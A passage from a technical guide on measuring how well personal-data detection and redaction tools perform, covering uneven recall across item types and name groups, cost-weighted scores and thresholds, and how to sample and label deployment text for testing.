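Here $w_g$ is the group's share of all true items and $r_g$ the recall on that group. Take a test set with 900 e-mail addresses and 100 rare names, and a tagger whose recall on the names halves when it moves to new text:

| Items | Number | Recall before | Found | Recall after | Found |
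|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 900 | 99% | 891 | 99% | 891 |
| Rare names | 100 | 60% | 60 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 951 | 92.1% | 921 |

The tagger now leaves 70 of the 100 names in the text, up from 40, but overall recall falls by three points, which many teams would accept. Even before the change, names made up a tenth of the items and 40 of the 49 misses.

### Locations, card numbers and religion

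Real tools show the same pattern. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared three tools for finding personal data on clean and irregular English text. The clean set had 100 examples, made by filling ten templates with invented names, addresses and numbers. The irregular set had 560 examples, made from 56 templates, with typos, shorthand, missing punctuation, mixed languages and similar problems. A detection counted as correct if it had the right category and overlapped any part of the gold span. This scoring is generous to a redaction tool, because it gives full credit for finding only half a surname.

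The tools were spaCy, a widely used language-processing library; Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for personal data; and a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, given instructions but no examples. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each tool only on the types of item it fully supports. Except in the last row, the figures below show recall on the clean set, then on the irregular set.

| Item | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5 |
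|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.733 → 0.777 |
| Locations | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.938 → 0.471 |
| Credit card numbers | not scored | 0.900 → 0.700 | 1.000 → 0.543 |
| Social security numbers | not scored | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| F1 on all scored types | 0.755 → 0.691 | 0.818 → 0.762 | 0.921 → 0.848 |

SpaCy's recall on locations fell by 27 points, but its F1 fell by only six because its recall on names hardly changed and its precision stayed at 0.68. The gap between its recall on names and on locations grew from 24 points to 49. Presidio found every social security number in both sets because it matches a fixed pattern of digits, which messy surrounding text does not change. The same approach fails when the item itself departs from the pattern, as in an e-mail address written with "at" and "dot".

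Presidio uses spaCy to find names and locations, so their figures are identical and the table contains only two independent results for locations. Zafar and Nowaczyk blame many of the misses on invented towns such as "Salaston", which no model can have seen. That may explain why recall was only 0.725 on clean text, which also contained invented towns. The further fall must therefore come at least partly from the irregular text around them.

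Redaction would still hide some of the items counted as misses in this table. Qwen often included the town in a longer span that it labelled as an address, and it labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers. SpaCy labelled some towns, such as "East David", as people. Software that masks every detection would hide all of these, although a database built from the same output would contain errors. The share of personal data that would leak from irregular text is therefore lower than the 21.3% that Zafar and Nowaczyk estimate Qwen fails to detect.

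The 56 irregular templates reflect two researchers' idea of messy text rather than a sample of real traffic, and each of the seven kinds of irregularity supplies the same number of examples. SpaCy's F1 was 0.522 on typos and 0.770 on conversational text, so its average would change with the mix of irregularities. The experiment is good evidence that detection is more fragile for locations than for social security numbers, but it cannot be used to predict how many locations a tool will miss in a company's support e-mails.

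Presidio did much worse in a test that covered more types of personal information. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages, with 51 types of personal information. They sorted the types into three tiers of sensitivity. The high tier includes religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and date of birth. The middle tier includes names, account numbers and contact details, and the low tier includes details such as city and job title.

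Presidio's recall was 0.23 on the low tier and 0.07 on the high tier. The other four detectors each had their highest recall on the high tier: 0.42 for GLiNER (a small model that finds whatever categories the user names), 0.57 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2% of items in shortened form, such as "J. Smith", while the two large language models found 78% and 84%.

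Presidio's overall recall on irregular text was much higher in *Mind the Gap*, at 0.78, but Zafar and Nowaczyk used only English and left out types that Presidio does not fully support. REDACT's results include every type in every language, and Presidio found almost no items of many types. Its score of 0.07 probably reflects both items it was never set up to look for and items it failed to recognise. Both are equally bad for someone who needs those items removed, but the remedy for unsupported types may be to add new rules to the tool.

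The tiers themselves are uncertain. When two annotators checked a sample of 510 items, they agreed on the tier 90.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.25:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With observed agreement $p_o=0.905$, a kappa of 0.25 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement $p_e$ of about 87%. Chance agreement is that high when one answer is much more common than the others, and kappa can then be low even if people disagree about few items. Still, the 90.5% agreement is weaker evidence for the tiers than it appears. Random mistakes in assigning tiers would tend to shrink the differences between them, so such mistakes are unlikely to have created Presidio's gap. Vats and colleagues also warn that generated text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text does, which would inflate the language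 models' scores on the high tier.

### Items that depend on the words around them

Some items identify themselves, while others look like personal data only because of a nearby clue. OpenAI tested this on Privacy Filter with short synthetic examples in English. According to OpenAI's model card, one set of 1,181 examples put the clue first, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". A second set of 1,179 put it after the item, and a third set of 1,200 contained the item alone. Recall varied enormously by category:

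| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Password or access key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Postal address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Overall | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

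Recall on dates was 11 points lower than on e-mail addresses when a clue came before the item, and 74 points lower when there was no clue. A test set of mostly e-mail addresses would have shown almost no loss in recall. The model missed more than half of the postal addresses even when a clear clue came before them.

Privacy Filter's recall on phone numbers fell from 0.919 to 0.574 when the clue came after the number instead of before it, even though the sentence contained the same information and the model can use context on both sides. This may be because the model began as a generative model that processed text only from left to right, but the test does not establish that.

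The examples without a clue are a partly unfair test. Nobody can tell from a bare date whether it is someone's birthday, and Privacy Filter's own definition covers only dates that identify a private person. But such items do occur in practice, for example in a spreadsheet column whose heading the model never receives. If the model misses them, they stay visible even when the user wants them hidden.

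*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification tools on templates made from real hospital discharge records. Two of the hardest templates contained long medication histories with names scattered among the entries, where the surrounding text gave little sign that a word was a name. Recall also fell as notes became longer and contained more distinct names.

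### Whose names the tools miss

Tools also miss the names of some groups of people more often than those of others. Researchers usually test this by putting different names into the same sentences, so that any difference in recall must come from the names.

In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) tested models on 123 first names in eight groups. spaCy's small English model recognised White men's names in 77% of cases and Black women's in 30%. In a recurrent model built on ELMo, which builds word representations from characters, the groups ranged only from 81% to 93%, with the highest rate for Muslim men's names. Mishra and colleagues attribute part of the general pattern to CoNLL-2003, whose training articles mention many more men than women and more White names than others. That cannot directly explain spaCy's results, because its models were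 trained on OntoNotes. Each group also had only 15 or 16 names, so a few difficult ones can lower its average considerably.

A group's names may do badly simply because they are rare. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, controlled for this by comparing names that are about equally common in the United States. They counted a name as belonging to a group if more than 75% of the people with that name reported that group, and inserted it into 32 messages from customer-service chats. The table gives the share of first names that each tool missed:

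| Tool | Asian and Pacific Islander names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention | 51.2% | 18.6% |
| Presidio | 29.2% | 25.8% |

The differences were statistically significant for Amazon and Google but not for Presidio. Many of the Asian names that the tools missed most often had only two letters and were also English words, such as "My", "In" and "So". Across all groups, the tools missed 42% of first names with another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. At almost every name length, the tools missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White names, so length does not fully explain the differences.

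No single ranking of groups holds for every tool and every list of names. On first names from New York birth records, Amazon missed fewer Asian and Pacific Islander names (21.3%) than White ones (26.9%). Google missed 62.8% of Black girls' names on that list and 25.2% of White boys'. On the full names of members of Congress, Google missed 12.1% for Asian and Pacific Islander members and 6.7% for the group that Mansfield and colleagues call White or other. A surname gives the tool more information and makes the difference much smaller in percentage points, though the rate for Asian and Pacific Islander members is still almost twice the other group's.

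The clinical study by Xiao and colleagues is closer to a real use, because its templates average nearly 13,000 characters and its names include surnames. They filled 100 templates with names from 16 sets, which varied by gender, race, popularity and decade, and obtained 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. To measure unevenness, they averaged the distance between each group's recall $R_g$ and the recall $R$ of all the groups together:

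$$\text{recall equality difference}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}|R_g-R|$$

They also reported the largest single distance. The figures for five of the tools, and for GPT-4, which they tested separately, were:

| Tool | Overall recall | Average difference by race | Largest difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.980 | 0.001 | not listed |
| Flair, large model | 0.974 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| NeuroNER | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
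| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 0.925 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention | 0.869 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Philter | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

NeuroNER, a recurrent network trained on clinical records, has a good average but the widest gap, with its lowest recall on Asian names. The 0.089 gap understates the difference between groups because the combined recall includes the Asian names. All four groups are the same size, so if recall on Asian names was 0.089 below the combined figure, the other three groups must have averaged about 0.03 above it, a difference of roughly 0.12. Gender mattered much less, with an average difference of at most 0.013 in any tool.

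Philter, a rule-based tool, misses about a fifth of the names in each group. A small difference between groups is therefore not evidence that a tool is safe to use.

Difficult text often widens the gaps between groups, but not always. On the 20 templates with the lowest recall, the average difference by race was larger than on the full set for six of the nine original tools, and the difference by popularity was larger for seven. Some of these increases are within sampling error, and in Stanza, another language-processing library, the difference by race shrank.

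Training can also widen these differences, even while overall recall improves. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy on clinical text filled with popular names, its recall rose from 0.623 to 0.737, but the average difference between popular and less popular names grew from 0.025 to 0.127. When they used a varied set of names in the same text, recall reached 0.950 and the difference fell to 0.005. Overall recall alone would not have shown that the difference grew in the first case.

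Large language models still fail on some names, despite GPT-4's small differences. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For instance, "Adomite" is a surname and "adamite" is a mineral. They put each name into two-sentence texts that could be about a person or a thing. Across 12 models, recall on these names was 20–40% lower than on popular American first names. Even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of them on average.

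Pham and colleagues chose both the names and the sentences to be confusing, so these figures do not estimate how often the models miss names in ordinary text. They do show that a model can perform almost equally across broad ethnic groups and still miss many names that resemble something else. Testers who compare only the usual demographic groups would overlook these errors.

There is less evidence on how errors vary by region. Privacy Filter's developers warn that it may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. In their results by language, on synthetic text in 13 languages, recall ranged from 0.931 in Portuguese to 0.801 in Hausa. These figures combine all categories of personal data, so they do not measure how well the model finds a Nigerian name in an English document.

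### When uneven errors are harmless

Uneven errors do little damage if the missed items matter no more than the others, or if something else catches them. Presidio's rules for social security numbers can catch those that a language model misses, and a clerk who reads every document before release may notice a surname that the software left in. A second check only helps if it does not miss the same items. For example, adding spaCy to Presidio would not help with locations, because Presidio already uses it.

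The task matters as well. Suppose a tagger finds each mention of a rare name with a probability of 60%, and the name occurs three times in a document. If misses are independent, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{at least one found})=1-0.4^3=93.6\%,\qquad P(\text{all found})=0.6^3=21.6\%.$$

If misses were independent, a search engine that needs to know whether the person appears in the document would usually be right, but a redaction tool would hide every mention of the name in just over one document in five. A model that misses a name once is likely to miss it again, which brings both success rates closer to 60%.

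Because a note can mention names several times, the share of notes with a missed name can be much higher than the share of mentions missed. The notes in Xiao and colleagues' study contain about seven name mentions each. Flair's recall was 97.4%, so if its misses were independent, roughly one note in six would contain at least one name it missed. The true share is probably lower, because misses tend to cluster in the same notes, but it is likely to be well above the 2.6% of mentions that Flair missed.

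When a tagger is used for counting, uneven errors can do more harm than low average accuracy. If a newspaper mentions two groups equally often and a tagger finds 95% of one group's names and 80% of the other's, the first group will appear to receive 54% of the mentions. A tagger that found 80% of both would miss more names but get the proportions right.

### Who decides what is important

A breakdown of errors by importance depends on who ranked the items. REDACT's high tier draws mainly on the special categories in European data-protection law, to which its designers added date of birth, and they put names in the middle tier. For American health records, the Safe Harbor rules under the health privacy law HIPAA require the removal of 18 types of identifier, including names. A hospital preparing records for research would need almost the opposite order from REDACT's, because it has to remove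 the patient's name but keep the diagnosis for researchers to study. REDACT's high-tier recall would be a poor guide for that hospital, even if annotators agreed closely on the tiers.

A model's developers also make some of these decisions in advance, and an organisation that uses the default categories accepts them, even if nobody there has read the list. For example, none of Privacy Filter's categories covers religion, so a user who needs to detect it has to retrain the model or use another tool.

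The people harmed by a miss are often not the ones who choose the list. A patient whose name stays in a released record has usually had no say in whether the hospital tested rare names separately. The law sets a minimum, but it does not specify how many missed surnames are acceptable in exchange for keeping a useful date. The organisation that releases the text has to decide this, preferably with advice from people whose data it holds. It has to decide before it sees the scores, because afterwards it is too easy to conclude that the items the tool missed were not important.

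## Choosing scores and thresholds that reflect the cost of errors

How much harm a tagging error does depends on how people use the output. If a newspaper tags its archive for search, missing one mention of a politician does little harm. If a hospital releases patient records, a single missed surname may expose someone, while wrongly masking a drug name only makes the record less useful. The score should reflect these differences, and also whether the harm comes from a single mention or from anything left visible about a person.

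An evaluation should also measure the output people will receive. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) scored several models on Russian text, first alone and then inside a pipeline that relabels and merges their detections. GLiNER2 Multi had the highest F1 on names when run alone (85.2), but it scored only 60.6 in the pipeline, where a smaller model reached 75.7. Minko and colleagues suspect that GLiNER2 returned names in fragments, which strict span matching counts as errors. Masking all the fragments would still hide the name, so even the pipeline scores may be a poor measure of redaction.

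### Recall by type and for the worst group

An average can hide poor recall on some types of item, and the easiest way to reveal this is to report recall separately for each type. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* gives separate figures for a tool that removes identifiers from reports about children. The tool found at least 92% of names, addresses and phone numbers, but only 61–62% of hospitals and early learning centres. Those results are acceptable to someone who worries mainly about names, but not to someone who thinks a child's nursery would identify the family.

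A long list of recalls does not rank two tools, though. Worst-group recall reduces the list to its lowest value:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_g R_g$$

Worst-group recall is the lowest recall for any group, where the groups can be types of item or groups of people. Unlike average recall, it doesn't rise when a tool gets better at finding e-mail addresses but still misses the rare names. However, it doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that masks every word gets a perfect score. It also doesn't weight groups by importance, so the score may depend on a group that hardly matters.

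When a group has few examples, chance alone can make a tool look less accurate for that group than for others. Suppose a tool finds exactly 90% of names in each of ten groups, and a tester tries 20 names from each. The lowest of the ten measured recalls will average about 79%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures of the gaps between groups exaggerate them for this reason, especially when some groups are small. Dropping the small groups would remove the noise but also leave those people out of the test. It is better to collect more examples from them and to print the number of names tested next to each recall.

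### F-beta and the meaning of beta

Where F1 weights precision and recall equally, F-beta lets the tester favour one of them:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2 FN+FP}$$

The Fβ score is F1 when β = 1. It favours recall when β is higher and precision when β is lower. When the score is written in terms of error counts, a miss has the weight of β² false alarms. That is four for F2, although people often describe F2 as giving recall double weight.

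F-beta is familiar and easy to compute, and for a redaction tool F2 is usually closer to the user's priorities than F1. But with a large β, a tool can score well despite many false alarms. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* reports an F10 of 98% for a tool with a recall of 98% and a precision of 62%, which give an F1 of only 76%. For every 100 confidential words in the text, the tool removed about 60 others by mistake.

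*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) points out that when taggers make the same number of errors, F1 is higher for the one that marks more text. For example, three taggers might each make 90 errors on 1,000 tokens, 100 of which are names. The first makes 90 false alarms and no misses, the second makes 45 of each, and the third makes 90 misses and no false alarms. If both kinds of error matter equally, the three taggers are equally good, but their F1 scores are 0.69, 0.55 and 0.18.

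The trade-off also depends on how good the model is. A miss adds one to FN and takes one away from TP, so it lowers the score more than its weight of β² suggests. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) proves that maximising F1 is the same as minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a miss has weight $1-F^*/2$ and a false alarm $F^*/2$, where $F^*$ is the best F1 the model can reach. A miss counts as much as 1.2 false alarms when $F^*$ is 0.9, and as much as three when it is 0.5. Someone who tunes a tagger for F1 on news and again on tweets will therefore weigh misses against false alarms differently in each, although a missed name may do the same harm in both.

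### Expected cost

Expected cost avoids this by stating the exchange rate outright. For several types of item $k$, it is

$$EC=\sum_k c_k\,\pi_k\,(1-r_k)+c_{FA}\,(1-\pi)\,f$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of missing an item of type $k$, $\pi_k$ the share of tokens in deployment text that belong to that type, $r_k$ the recall on it, $c_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm, $\pi$ the sum of all the $\pi_k$, and $f$ the share of other tokens that the tagger wrongly marks. Ferrer notes that the error rates can come from a test set while the shares come from the text in use. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-beta.

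Suppose a hospital has 100,000 tokens of text with 100 names and 400 dates, each one token long. It decides that a missed name is as bad as 50 wrongly masked words and that a missed date is as bad as two.

| | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Names missed | 5 | 15 |
| Dates missed | 80 | 20 |
| Other words masked | 300 | 100 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Total cost | 710 | 890 |

B has a much higher F1, but A is the better choice for this hospital. Masking nothing would cost 5,800, and A removes about 88% of that cost while B removes about 85%. Ferrer recommends dividing the tagger's cost by the cost of the best tool that ignores the text, which here is one that masks nothing. A result above 1 means the hospital would do better without the tagger.

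The weakness of expected cost is that the costs supplied are often guesses. In this example, B has the lower expected cost if a missed name costs less than 32 false alarms. A hospital that is unsure whether the right number is 20 or 60 can't yet tell which tagger to buy, and it should report the break-even point along with the total. The formula also treats the harm from each error as separate, although 50 wrong masks on one page may make it unreadable. And since a large reduction in false alarms can outweigh a few disastrous misses in the total, it makes sense to also require a minimum recall on the items most harmful to miss.

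*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* treats re-identification risk as the product of three probabilities: that the tool leaks an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get access to the text. A leaked surname is harder to recognise if the tool replaces the names it finds with invented ones, and harder to reach in a secure research environment than on a public website. The same miss can therefore carry very different risks in different settings. The paper puts the probabilities of recognition and access near zero in a secure environment. That estimate relies on two studies of whether people can spot leaks and on the access controls working as designed, so it is weak grounds for accepting a tool with poor recall.

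Weights copied from someone else's project can be badly wrong for yours. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) average the F1 scores of 11 types of personal data with weights of 1, 3 and 9 for mild, medium and high risk. Names are in the mild group and the weights add up to 37, so a tool that never found a name but got every other type right would score 36/37, or 0.97. The low weight for names may be reasonable in their study, which tested whether chatbots repeat details such as card numbers, but a hospital could not use that score.

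It also helps to count the false alarms that come with each extra item found. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, fine-tuned BERT to mask names in reports of side effects sent to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Adding handwritten rules raised recall on name tokens only from 87% to 88% and cut precision from 55% to 26%. The rules found about two more name tokens, one of them a surname, and wrongly masked about 320 more words. F1 fell from 67% to 40%, but the rules are still worth having if missing a name is worse than wrongly masking about 160 words, and some data-protection officers would say it is.

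### Protecting whole persons and documents

A reader who sees a patient's name once knows who the patient is, however often the tool masked it elsewhere. If a tool has 95% recall on each mention and its misses are independent, the chance that it hides all ten mentions of a name is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%.$$

In practice, misses tend to cluster on the same names. In the extreme case, the tool finds either every mention of a name or none, and 95% of people are protected. In a less extreme case, the tool might find 99.5% of mentions for 90% of people, but only 54.5% for the other 10%, whose names are harder to detect. Recall per mention is still 95%, and the tool fully hides about 86% of people who appear ten times. Clustering therefore protects more people overall, but in this example it leaves almost everyone with a difficult name exposed.

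Meldau and colleagues' results show such clustering. Their test set had 5,042 reports, of which 71 contained names, and BERT missed 24 of the 179 name tokens. If the misses had been independent and the names evenly spread, about 22 reports would have leaked at least one name token. Only 13 did, though part of the difference may be because some reports contain many more names than others. Recall was 82% per report, compared with 87% per token. An expert read the 13 reports and judged that the leak would identify the person directly in one and indirectly in two. Most of the rest had leaked harmless fragments such as initials. Counting leaky documents gives a stricter score than counting tokens, but it can overstate the harm.

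The Text Anonymization Benchmark combines several of these ideas. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, had law students mark what a tool should mask in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to protect the person who brought the case. The annotators separated direct identifiers, such as a full name or case number, from indirect ones (quasi-identifiers), such as dates and places, which identify someone only in combination. The benchmark has a recall for each kind:

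$$ER=\frac{\text{identifiers with every mention masked}}{\text{all identifiers}}$$

A name with three of its four mentions masked counts as a miss. Because annotators can reasonably disagree about what to mask, the benchmark pools their choices, so an identifier that three people marked counts three times. Its precision weights each masked token $t$ by how much information it carried, $-\log \Pr(t)$, where the probability is BERT's estimate of that word from the rest of the document. Needlessly masking a word that is hard to guess from context therefore lowers precision more than needlessly masking a predictable one.

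| Tool, on the test judgments | Recall per token | Direct identifiers | Indirect identifiers | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.707 | 0.460 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| General name recogniser (RoBERTa) | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.515 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.850 |

Direct identifiers make up only about 6% of the mentions that need masking, so Presidio's failure on them barely affects its overall recall. Presidio missed every case number, and anyone can use that number to look up the applicant, so it hid no applicant's identity even when it masked the name. Even the score of 0.460 therefore overstates how well it protects people. The general recogniser caught the case numbers only because they happened to fit its category for plain numbers.

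Masking every marked identifier may still leave a person recognisable from the rest of the text. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, gave masked documents to a language model and asked it to infer facts about everyone mentioned. Let $O_i$ be the number of facts about person $i$ that the original text reveals and $A_i$ the number that the model can still work out. They define two scores, one for all the facts together and one that gives each of the $N$ people equal weight:

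$$CPR=1-\frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i},\qquad IPR=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{A_i}{O_i}$$

If the model recovers two of eight facts about an applicant and both facts about a witness, the collective rate (CPR) is 0.60 and the individual rate (IPR) is 0.375. The individual rate is lower because the witness has no protection.

On 144 of the court judgments, the fine-tuned Longformer masked 99.7% of direct identifiers, but the collective rate was only 0.33. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark's annotators set out to protect the applicant, while Oh and colleagues also counted judges and witnesses. That can't explain the whole gap, since the rate for applicants alone was only 0.38. These figures don't mean that a stranger could identify two thirds of the people, because all facts count equally, including sex, nationality and occupation, which Oh and colleagues list as a limitation. The scores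 are most useful for text that an organisation plans to publish, where a determined reader has time to piece the clues together.

### Thresholds when items are rare

Once the costs are known, they also determine the threshold. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the cheapest policy is to mark a token or document whenever

$$p>\frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

With a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

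Developers can get a similar effect during training. Pilán and colleagues trained versions of Longformer in which a miss was weighted the same as one, five or ten false alarms. As the weight increased, recall per token on the development set rose from 0.860 to 0.916 to 0.935, while precision fell from 0.925 to 0.843 to 0.795. By those figures, raising the weight from one to five adds roughly two false alarms for each miss avoided, and raising it from five to ten adds nearly four.

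A threshold that suits a benchmark can fail badly on text where the items are rarer. Take a detector of documents that contain an item, with a recall $r$ of 95% and a false-positive rate $f$ of 1%. If a share $\pi$ of documents contain one, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the documents that contain an item and 1% of those that don't. Its precision is about 99% when half the documents contain the item, but about 49% when one in a hundred does. In the second case, out of 10,000 documents, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 99. Reaching 90% precision at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

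The model's probabilities also become wrong when an item is more or less common in use than in the training data. If half the documents in the training benchmark contain the item but only one in a hundred does in use, the model's odds will be 99 times too high. This happens even if documents with the item and documents without it look the same as before. When the model gives a document a 90% probability of containing the item, the true probability is about 8%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold on the model's uncorrected output is therefore 9% on the benchmark and 91% in use.

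Names account for about 0.07% of the tokens in the Yellow Card reports, roughly a twentieth of their share in the hospital records that supplied most of the training data. BERT wrongly masked only 0.05% of the other tokens, yet its precision was 55%. With the same error rates and the same share of names as in the hospital records, its precision would have been about 96%. The low precision did little harm, because the tool left 97% of reports untouched and removed clinically relevant information from only about one in 160.

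### Setting a threshold on real conversations

Real text also contains things that resemble items but that benchmarks leave out, so the false-positive rate can change along with the share of items. Two researchers at Cisco, Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, dealt with this by setting thresholds on 100,000 real conversations with ChatGPT from a collection called WildChat. For each detector and each type of identifier, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on two benchmarks, and repeated the exercise with looser limits. The table gives recall on one of them, AI4Privacy, at limits of 0.1% and 0.5%:

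| Identifier | Cisco's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.983 → 0.994 | 0.982 → 0.997 | 0.990 → 0.994 |
| Phone number | 0.904 → 0.991 | 0.808 → 0.897 | 0.935 → 0.976 | 0.948 → 0.967 |
| Credit card number | 0.976 → 0.986 | 0.685 → 0.707 | 0.568 → 0.815 | not compared |
| Social security number | 0.923 → 0.970 | 0.494 → 0.586 | not compared | not compared |
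| Tax number | 0.854 → 0.953 | 0.637 → 0.674 | 0.395 → 0.678 | not compared |

The best detector of phone numbers is OpenAI's Privacy Filter when the limit on false alarms is 0.1%, and Cisco's detector when it is 0.5%. A buyer therefore has to know how many false alarms the organisation can handle before comparing recalls.

At the same false-positive rate, precision depends on how common an identifier is. Phone numbers occur in 0.41% of the WildChat conversations. If Cisco's detector had the same recall there as on the benchmark, about 79% of its phone-number flags would be correct at the 0.1% limit, and about 45% at the 0.5% limit. For an identifier that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong even at the 0.1% limit.

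A language model, GPT-5 Mini, rather than a person, decided which identifiers each of the 100,000 conversations contained. Its mistakes matter because the limit allows a detector only about 100 wrong flags per type. If GPT-5 Mini overlooked 50 real phone numbers, a detector that found them all would have 50 correct flags counted as wrong, half of what the limit allows, and would need a higher threshold. GPT-5 Mini also labelled the training data for Cisco's detector and relabelled the benchmarks behind the recalls above, so any mistakes that GPT-5 Mini and the detector share would favour the detector.

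Hsu and Berlin also tried skipping the labels and counting every flag as a false positive. This can't work with a 0.1% limit, because genuine phone numbers alone exceed it. They add that other kinds of traffic may need new thresholds. They measured recall only on the benchmarks, so recall on the conversations is unknown. Even so, their method is much closer to real use than choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a benchmark.

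### Custom scores and comparison between models

Organisations that each use only a custom score cannot compare their results, so it helps to report a standard score as well, such as strict span F1, while basing the decision on the custom one. Publishing the number of misses for each type and the number of false alarms also lets other people apply their own costs to the same results. Ferrer adds that expected costs can be compared across datasets as long as the costs and the assumed share of items stay fixed, but F-beta scores cannot be compared across datasets with different shares of items.

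A custom score is also easier to manipulate. In the hospital example, the seller of tagger B could wait for the results and then claim that a missed name is as bad as 30 false alarms, which would put B ahead. The hospital should therefore write down how much each type of error counts, the groups and any minimum recall before anyone runs the test. The threshold should also be set before the test. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* treats it as part of the system, to be fixed during development. If a seller adjusts the threshold on the test set, the reported accuracy will not be that of the tool the hospital receives.

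## Sampling and labelling text from deployment

Once an organisation has decided how to count errors and fixed the threshold, it needs labelled text for the test. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI recommends that users test the model on their own kind of text, under their own rules, before putting it into production. How useful the test is depends on how people picked and labelled the documents and how many true items they found.

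### Drawing the sample

The organisation first has to decide which text the result should apply to. The definition should name the sources, period, languages and writers, such as "all discharge letters and nurses' notes from three hospitals over the past 12 months, in English or Spanish", rather than just "our clinical notes". People often sample whatever is easiest to export. Comparing the sample with the system's logs will reveal this without any labels. If one ward writes 30% of the documents but supplies 5% of the sample, or if nothing dates from August, the sample doesn't represent the chosen text. Exports can easily miss scanned pages and attachments, because the software may not be able to read them.

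The next choice is the sampling unit, which is usually the document. Both the tagger and the people labelling need more context than a single sentence gives, and document-level scores require whole documents. If documents are very long, testers can draw a few pages at random from each one, run the tagger on the full text and score only those pages. If one patient has many letters, it is better to sample patients than letters. A poor choice of unit tends to make the margin of error implausibly small. For example, a test on 5,000 names from only 30 case files is less precise than the number of names suggests.

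Software should then draw the sample from a saved list, using a recorded random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw. People who choose documents by hand tend to pick interesting ones, and replacing dull or illegible documents after the draw biases the sample in much the same way. If every document in the sample contains a name, or the file numbers run consecutively, the sample may not be random.

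A purely random draw may include very few documents from a small source. Stratifying solves this: the tester draws a set number from each source and restores the true proportions afterwards. If source $h$ has $N_h$ documents and the tester labels $n_h$ of them, then

$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{\sum_h (N_h/n_h)\,TP_h}{\sum_h (N_h/n_h)\,(TP_h+FN_h)}$$

Suppose a company has 90,000 letters and 10,000 chats and labels 200 of each. The tagger finds 380 of the 400 names in the letters and 140 of the 200 in the chats. Pooling these counts gives a recall of 86.7%. Each labelled letter stands for 450 letters, though, and each labelled chat for only 50 chats. Weighting the counts by these numbers gives a recall of 93.7%. If the overall figure shifts when the tester labels more chats, the tester may have left out the weights.

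### Labelling without the tagger's output

Annotators should mark every item in every sampled document, including documents where the tagger found nothing. Checking only what the tagger flagged is much quicker and measures precision, but it leaves out the items the tagger missed, so recall comes out at 100% however many there are.

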